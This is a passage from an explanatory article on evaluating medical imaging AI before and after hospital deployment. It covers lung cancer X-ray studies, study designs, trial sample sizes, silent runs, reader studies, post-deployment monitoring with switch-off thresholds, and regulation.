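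The 53 patients in the second row might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had acted on the AI result. The gap between 106 and 38 days is 68 days, far more than any change to the queue could save. Saving 68 days for each of these 53 patients would average roughly six days per patient across all 558.

That is an upper limit, and the true gain could be much smaller. "Abnormal" covers any of the AI model's findings, so the model may have marked the heart or the wrong lung and missed the cancer. The 450 cancers that both called abnormal were probably also easier to see and diagnose, so the others might have taken longer than their 38 days to diagnose even with a prompt referral. Earlier diagnosis also might not have made treatment work better.

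The reporters had also seen the AI result and still called these X-rays normal. Showing them the marks was therefore not enough to change the report, and a hospital would need some further step, such as a second human reading. Even this might not have helped, because the reviewers recommended no action on X-rays from patients who went on to have 57 lung cancers, probably including some of the 53. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

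Sending every patient with a dismissed mark for a CT scan would find some of these cancers sooner. But the reviewers judged 11,284 opacity marks false, and a scan for each could have nearly doubled the number of CT scans in the trial. Patients who needed a scan for other reasons might then have waited longer.

The possible gains also depend on the product. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* reports a comparison of seven AI models, including qXR, on X-rays from 5,235 patients. Their sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. A more accurate model might catch more of the cancers that reporters overlook, but it would probably not have changed LungIMPACT's main result, because qXR already classified the X-ray as abnormal in 90% of the cancers.

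### 209 cancers without a control group

A much larger study seems to show that AI does find such cancers. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that an AI model analysed 494,688 routine X-rays at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Staff selected 4,288 of them for follow-up, which led to 209 new cancer diagnoses. The source is a conference abstract that Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the software company Carebot, presented at a 2026 European Society for Medical Oncology congress.

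The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have found without the AI model. If they would have found 180, for example, the model added 29, or one for every 17,000 X-rays. If they would have found only 60, it added 149, or one for every 3,300.

Besides introducing the software, the hospitals had an external panel give the X-rays flagged by the AI model an additional review, and staff checked each month what had happened to the patients. A second human reading can find cancers without AI, so the panel may account for some of the benefit.

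An earlier abstract by Kvak and colleagues, in *Research Presentation Session* from a European Society of Radiology congress, shows how far the panel narrowed down the AI model's findings. In six months at nine Czech hospitals, the model found abnormalities on 16,030 of 96,459 X-rays. Radiologists from the hospitals and from Carebot reduced these to 837 suspicious ones. At the time of the abstract, 211 patients had gone on to further tests, which found 54 new cancers. Carebot and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb supported the work, and Kvak and colleagues acknowledge that it had no control group from the same period.

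Kvak also reported that, in the larger study, 44.1% of patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients with a previously known or treated cancer. This difference doesn't show that AI led to earlier detection, because people with a known cancer have often had more time for it to spread. A fairer comparison would be with newly diagnosed patients at similar hospitals that did not use the software.

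## Which evaluation answers which question before deployment

Before buying an AI model, a hospital needs to know whether it adds information, whether clinicians use it well and whether patients benefit. Most studies can answer only one or two of these questions. The table compares the study designs used in the main cases.

| Study | What varied | Who decided | Reference standard | Main outcome | Question it could answer |
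|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 radiologists | AI predictions and patient history | Radiologists, on stored cases | Panel of five specialists | Distance from the panel's answer | Added information, good use |
| Boston X-rays (Guo and colleagues) | Information given to an ideal user | A computer program | Blood tests | Value of the best decision | Added information |
| First Epic sepsis model (Kamran and colleagues) | Cut-off time for scores | The model alone | Sepsis criteria | AUC | Added information, indirectly |
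| Planted errors (Jabbour and colleagues) | Biased or standard predictions, heat maps | Hospital clinicians, online | Doctors' review of the records | Correct diagnoses | Good use |
| Pulmonary embolism software | Date each site started | Radiologists in daily work | None independent | Agreement, workload, deaths | None with confidence |
| MASAI | AI-supported or double reading, by woman | Radiologists who saw the AI score | Cancers found at screening or within two years | Interval cancers | Patient benefit, in part |
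| LungIMPACT | Order of the queue, by day | Radiologists and radiographers | Not needed for waiting times | Time to CT and diagnosis | Patient benefit of faster reports |
| SCREEN | Visible or silent alerts, by ward | Nurses and doctors | Not needed for deaths | Deaths in hospital within 90 days | Patient benefit |

Some results seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. The 227 radiologists in the experiment read no better with AI predictions, while radiologists in MASAI found 29% more cancers with AI support. The experiment changed only what a single radiologist saw, whereas MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw. MASAI is more useful to a screening programme that wants to adopt its whole procedure, but the experiment is better for finding out why radiologists misuse a prediction.

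Studies without a control group often report larger benefits than studies with one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found larger gains in cancer detection in before-and-after audits than in the one randomised trial that showed a gain. A screening programme that introduces AI may also get new machines or recall more women, and an audit can't easily separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the AI.

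### What a simulation leaves untested

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts that decides which questions to ask and which tests to order. The study used 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records. Doctors and MAI-DxO started each case with limited information and could request more, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). One AI system answered their requests from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

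MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. In the emergency cases, it correctly diagnosed 80% and the physicians 47%. This is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than a generalist working alone at diagnosing well-documented cases.

However, no doctor worked with MAI-DxO, so the results don't show whether doctors would accept its correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones. The complex cases included no healthy people, so they can't show how often it would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The simulation also left out delays in getting test results, injuries from unnecessary biopsies, and patients who forget symptoms or describe them badly.

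The physicians' scores also depended on their working conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians, who worked without reference materials, solved only 22% of the complex cases, and that the study did not include the specialist teams that would often take over such cases in a hospital.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with independent evaluations by physicians. This comparison will test MAI-DxO's accuracy on real patients, but if the physicians never see its assessments, the study won't show how well physicians would use them.

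### Four tests before anyone acts on the output

A hospital can begin with a local validation, an audit of added information, a silent run and a reader study, which all carry little risk for patients. If the model passes, the hospital can introduce it in a randomised or stepped rollout and then monitor it.

For the local validation, the hospital runs the model on a consecutive series of its own stored X-rays. Good results elsewhere are a weak guide to how the model will perform locally. The mammography review, for example, found an average AUC of 0.89, but its 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.73 to 0.96.

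A model's sensitivity can change even if its AUC doesn't. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes LuAna, a chest X-ray tool developed with Brazil's Ministry of Health. Its AUC for atelectasis was 0.77 in internal validation and 0.81 on a separate set of X-rays, so it ranked patients about as well on both. But its sensitivity fell from 88% to 55%, which means it missed 45 of every 100 cases instead of 12, while its specificity rose from 49% to 87%.

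The hospital should also check groups in which the model might do worse, such as patients X-rayed in bed. Small groups give imprecise estimates. If the model finds 18 of 20 pneumothoraces, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. An expert panel also needs to read a random sample of the X-rays that were normal according to both the model and the original report, so that the hospital can estimate how many abnormalities both missed.

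The model fails this step if its sensitivity or specificity, overall or in an important patient group, is below a minimum the hospital set in advance. A different threshold may solve the problem, but the hospital has to test it on different X-rays from the ones used to choose it.

The audit of added information compares how well an ideal user would decide with the existing reports alone and with the predictions added. The model fails if the predictions would almost never change a decision at the hospital's own threshold. For a model that uses patient records, the hospital should count only scores produced before doctors ordered the relevant tests or treatment. A model that fails might still save time or replace a second reader, but the hospital would have to test it for that purpose.

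In a silent run, the model processes patients' data in real time, but staff don't see its output. This reveals problems that don't show up in stored cases, such as missing data or scores that arrive too late. For example, a silent run would have shown that nearly all the pulmonary embolism alerts arrived after someone had opened the scan. It also shows how many false alarms staff would face each day.

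In a study led from Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and registered with ISRCTN, an AI model analyses chest X-rays at several hospitals without changing patients' usual care, and researchers track lung cancers.

A silent run raises an ethical problem if the model detects a tumour that the report missed. The hospital could have someone outside the clinical team review serious disagreements after a fixed delay and contact the patient's doctor if necessary. This changes some patients' care, so the researchers should record the original report and prediction before the review.

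The last of these tests is a reader study with planted errors. The hospital's own clinicians read stored cases with and without the model, and some of the predictions are wrong. The errors should resemble those from the silent run, since clinicians may reject an absurd prediction but accept a plausible one. If the researchers announce the planted errors, the clinicians will probably be more careful than usual.

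A reader study has to include more model errors than occur in practice, so the hospital has to weight the results by the model's real error rate. With effects as large as those in the Michigan experiment, the harm from wrong predictions would outweigh the benefit from correct ones if more than about a fifth of the predictions were wrong. The model fails if clinicians do worse on average with it, or if they start to miss a dangerous finding they would have noticed on their own.

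### How many X-rays a trial needs

To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital has to compare patients whose clinicians saw the output with patients whose clinicians did not. Even a comparison of how many cancers radiologists find can be very large. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether an AI model raises sensitivity for lung cancer from 80% to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the trial needs

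n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²,

or about 900 cancers. About 0.6% of the X-rays in LungIMPACT came from patients with a lung cancer diagnosis. At that rate, 900 cancers require 150,000 X-rays per arm. A trial the size of LungIMPACT, with about 280 cancers per arm, could reliably detect only a rise from 80% to about 89%.

RADICAL, a Glasgow study of the same software, aims to test whether it shortens reporting times for suspicious X-rays (McConnachie, Germeni and colleagues, 2024). The trial listing *Using AI to detect lung cancer from chest x-rays* gives an expected enrolment of 60,000. That is large for a study of reporting times, but at LungIMPACT's cancer rate it would include only about 360 cancers.

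Other designs need very different numbers to detect the same five-point rise:

| Design | Cancers in total | X-rays in total | Main cost in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | 1,800 | 300,000 | Radiologists may carry habits from one group to the other |
| Read the same X-rays both ways | 340 | 57,000 | The study can't compare patient outcomes |
| Read the same X-rays both ways, half with cancer | 340 | 680 | Readers expect more disease than usual |
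| Randomise hospitals | 3,400 | 560,000 | A few unusual hospitals can distort the result |

Paired readings need fewer cases because only the cancers on which the two readings differ affect the result. The table assumes that, of every 100 cancers, radiologists using the AI model find 8 they would otherwise have missed and miss 3 they would otherwise have found. If the readings differed more often in both directions, the study would need more cases. The calculation ignores differences between radiologists, so the study would still need enough of them to account for those differences.

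Enrichment reduces the number of X-rays needed from 57,000 to 680 because researchers don't have to wait for cancers to turn up. But they have to choose known cancers, which may be easier to see than the ones doctors haven't found yet.

Randomising hospitals instead of patients requires a larger sample because patients at one hospital share the same radiologists and scanners. The sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of cancers per hospital and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike results are within a hospital than between hospitals. With 45 cancers per hospital and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is 1.88, so each arm needs 38 hospitals instead of 20. However, no radiologist has to switch between the two ways of working, and a hospital can change its whole pathway, for example by adding same-day CT scans.

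### LuAna: a stepped rollout to general practitioners

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the AI model and then switches to it in random order. With three cities, the schedule might look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | Without AI | With AI | With AI | With AI |
| City B | Without AI | Without AI | With AI | With AI |
| City C | Without AI | Without AI | Without AI | With AI |

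In month 2, researchers can compare City A with the two cities that are still waiting, and with its own results from month 1. The analysis also has to estimate and remove any trend over time, because the months with AI come later on average. If doctors improved by two percentage points a month for some other reason, the months with AI in the table would average 3.3 points better than the months without it, even if the AI model had no effect.

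The LuAna trial uses the design in nine Brazilian cities, which start in three batches. The participants are general practitioners and other doctors who are not radiologists. They capture each chest X-ray with an app and record whether it is normal and which of five types of finding it shows. After a city switches to using the model, doctors still record their own reading first, then see the model's probabilities and a heat map and can revise their answer. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the doctor's answer or the model's, and a third settles disagreements. The model stays the same throughout the trial.

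Da Silva and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct readings from 67% to 77%. They assumed an ICC of only 0.001 to 0.003, and the trial would have less power if the cities differ more than that. Their average cluster size of 37 presumably means 37 X-rays per city in each of the ten time periods, because 37 per city overall would total only 333, about half of what even a trial that randomised individual patients would need.

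Because doctors record their own reading before seeing the model's prediction, researchers can measure how often the model leads doctors to abandon a right answer and how often a wrong one. They can also check whether doctors' own readings get better or worse after months of using the model.

The design also favors the AI model in some ways. Doctors look at the X-ray again after seeing the output, while doctors in the control periods record only one reading, so part of any gain may come from the second look. The primary outcome is whether the doctor correctly identifies any of the five findings, so doctors could score better by calling more X-rays abnormal. The secondary results on specificity will be important for checking whether false positives also rise.

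The trial can't show whether patients benefit, because doctors see the output only after they have decided on the patient's care. It also doesn't measure illness or deaths. Data collection was due to end in September 2026, and da Silva and colleagues expect to publish the results by January 2027.

### Monitoring and when to stop

A model that passes every test can still get worse when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, treats different patients or installs a software update. The share of X-rays the model flags is easy to track, and a sudden change is a useful warning. But sensitivity can fall while that share stays the same, so experts also have to keep checking a sample of cases, including some that the model did not flag.

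The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it switch the model off. Suppose the model had a sensitivity of 90% in the silent run, and a panel now checks 50 confirmed cases of disease each month. If the sensitivity hasn't changed, the model will miss about five of them in an average month. If the hospital switches the model off whenever the model misses ten or more in a month, the chance of switching off a model that still has 90% sensitivity is 2.5% in any month but 26% over a year.

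If the hospital stops only at 12 or more misses, the chance of a false alarm over a year falls to about 4%. But if sensitivity dropped to 80%, the hospital would take an average of three and a half months to notice. Checking more cases would shorten the delay but take more expert time. The hospital should also investigate any missed finding that seriously harms a patient, without waiting for the monthly count.

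These checks show whether the model still works. To find out whether it still helps, the hospital could randomly hide the output for a small share of patients and compare their results with those of other patients. This would also show whether clinicians can still read well without the model, as they would have to if the hospital switched it off.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

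Most imaging AI in the United States reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Tests on stored images, such as reader studies, can be enough for clearance. Clearance can therefore be good evidence of accuracy, but it usually doesn't show that patients benefit. The FDA can also authorise a manufacturer's plan for certain updates in advance, so a hospital may receive a changed model without a new FDA review.

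The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to assess the clinical evidence before they sell a product and to keep collecting data afterwards, but don't generally require a randomised trial for diagnostic software. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for most medical AI that needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers must design these systems so that users can remain aware of automation bias. These requirements were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027.

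NICE advises on whether the NHS should use a product, a separate decision from whether a manufacturer may sell it. In 2023, NICE concluded that more research was needed before it could recommend AI software for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer.

Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose about a study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents STARD-AI, the most recent of the four main guidelines, as a minimum set of criteria.

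| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from and how the researchers tested the model |
| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction models | How the developers built the model, and its calibration |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with clinicians | How clinicians used the output, and any errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The model's version, its inputs and how people used its output |

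None of the four guidelines sets a minimum accuracy or requires researchers to measure patient benefit. The LuAna trial, for example, follows CONSORT-AI but has no patient outcomes. The guidelines make it easier to see what a study tested, but a hospital still has to judge whether the study tested what the hospital needs to know.

### Trials first or earlier release

The case for requiring trials before deployment is that a plausible benefit may not appear. Woznitza and colleagues found that faster reporting of suspicious X-rays had no measurable effect on how quickly cancer was diagnosed, although it had seemed likely to help. Trials also become harder to run once hospitals depend on a tool, as some already did on sepsis alerts. Without a control group, hospitals may not discover that a tool causes unnecessary scans or makes clinicians less careful.

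One argument for earlier release is that a trial with 300,000 X-rays, as in the sample-size example, could take years, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results came out. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021, and researchers have since tested a newer version of its model that scores cancers differently. Waiting can also harm patients, especially where a general practitioner reads X-rays without a radiologist and even an imperfect model might help.

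Monitoring only partly addresses the objection to early release. It can detect a fall in sensitivity, but without a comparison group it can't show that patients would have done just as well without the tool. It also works only if the hospital pays for the checks and is willing to switch off software that its staff like.

Whether a trial should come before deployment depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A hospital could reasonably start using the model after a local validation, a silent run and a reader study if a radiologist still reads every image first and the model only suggests a second look. If nobody else reads the image, a trial should come first, because a missed finding may go unnoticed for months. The mammography review similarly supports AI as a second reader in programmes that validate and monitor it, but finds no adequate evidence for replacing the radiologist.

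A gradual rollout can also serve as a trial. England plans to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust by 2029, and the trusts that don't have it yet can't all start on the same day. If the NHS chose their order at random, it could compare cancer diagnoses and CT scans at trusts with and without the software during the rollout. Trusts that already use AI couldn't be included, so the comparison becomes less informative the longer the NHS waits to randomize.
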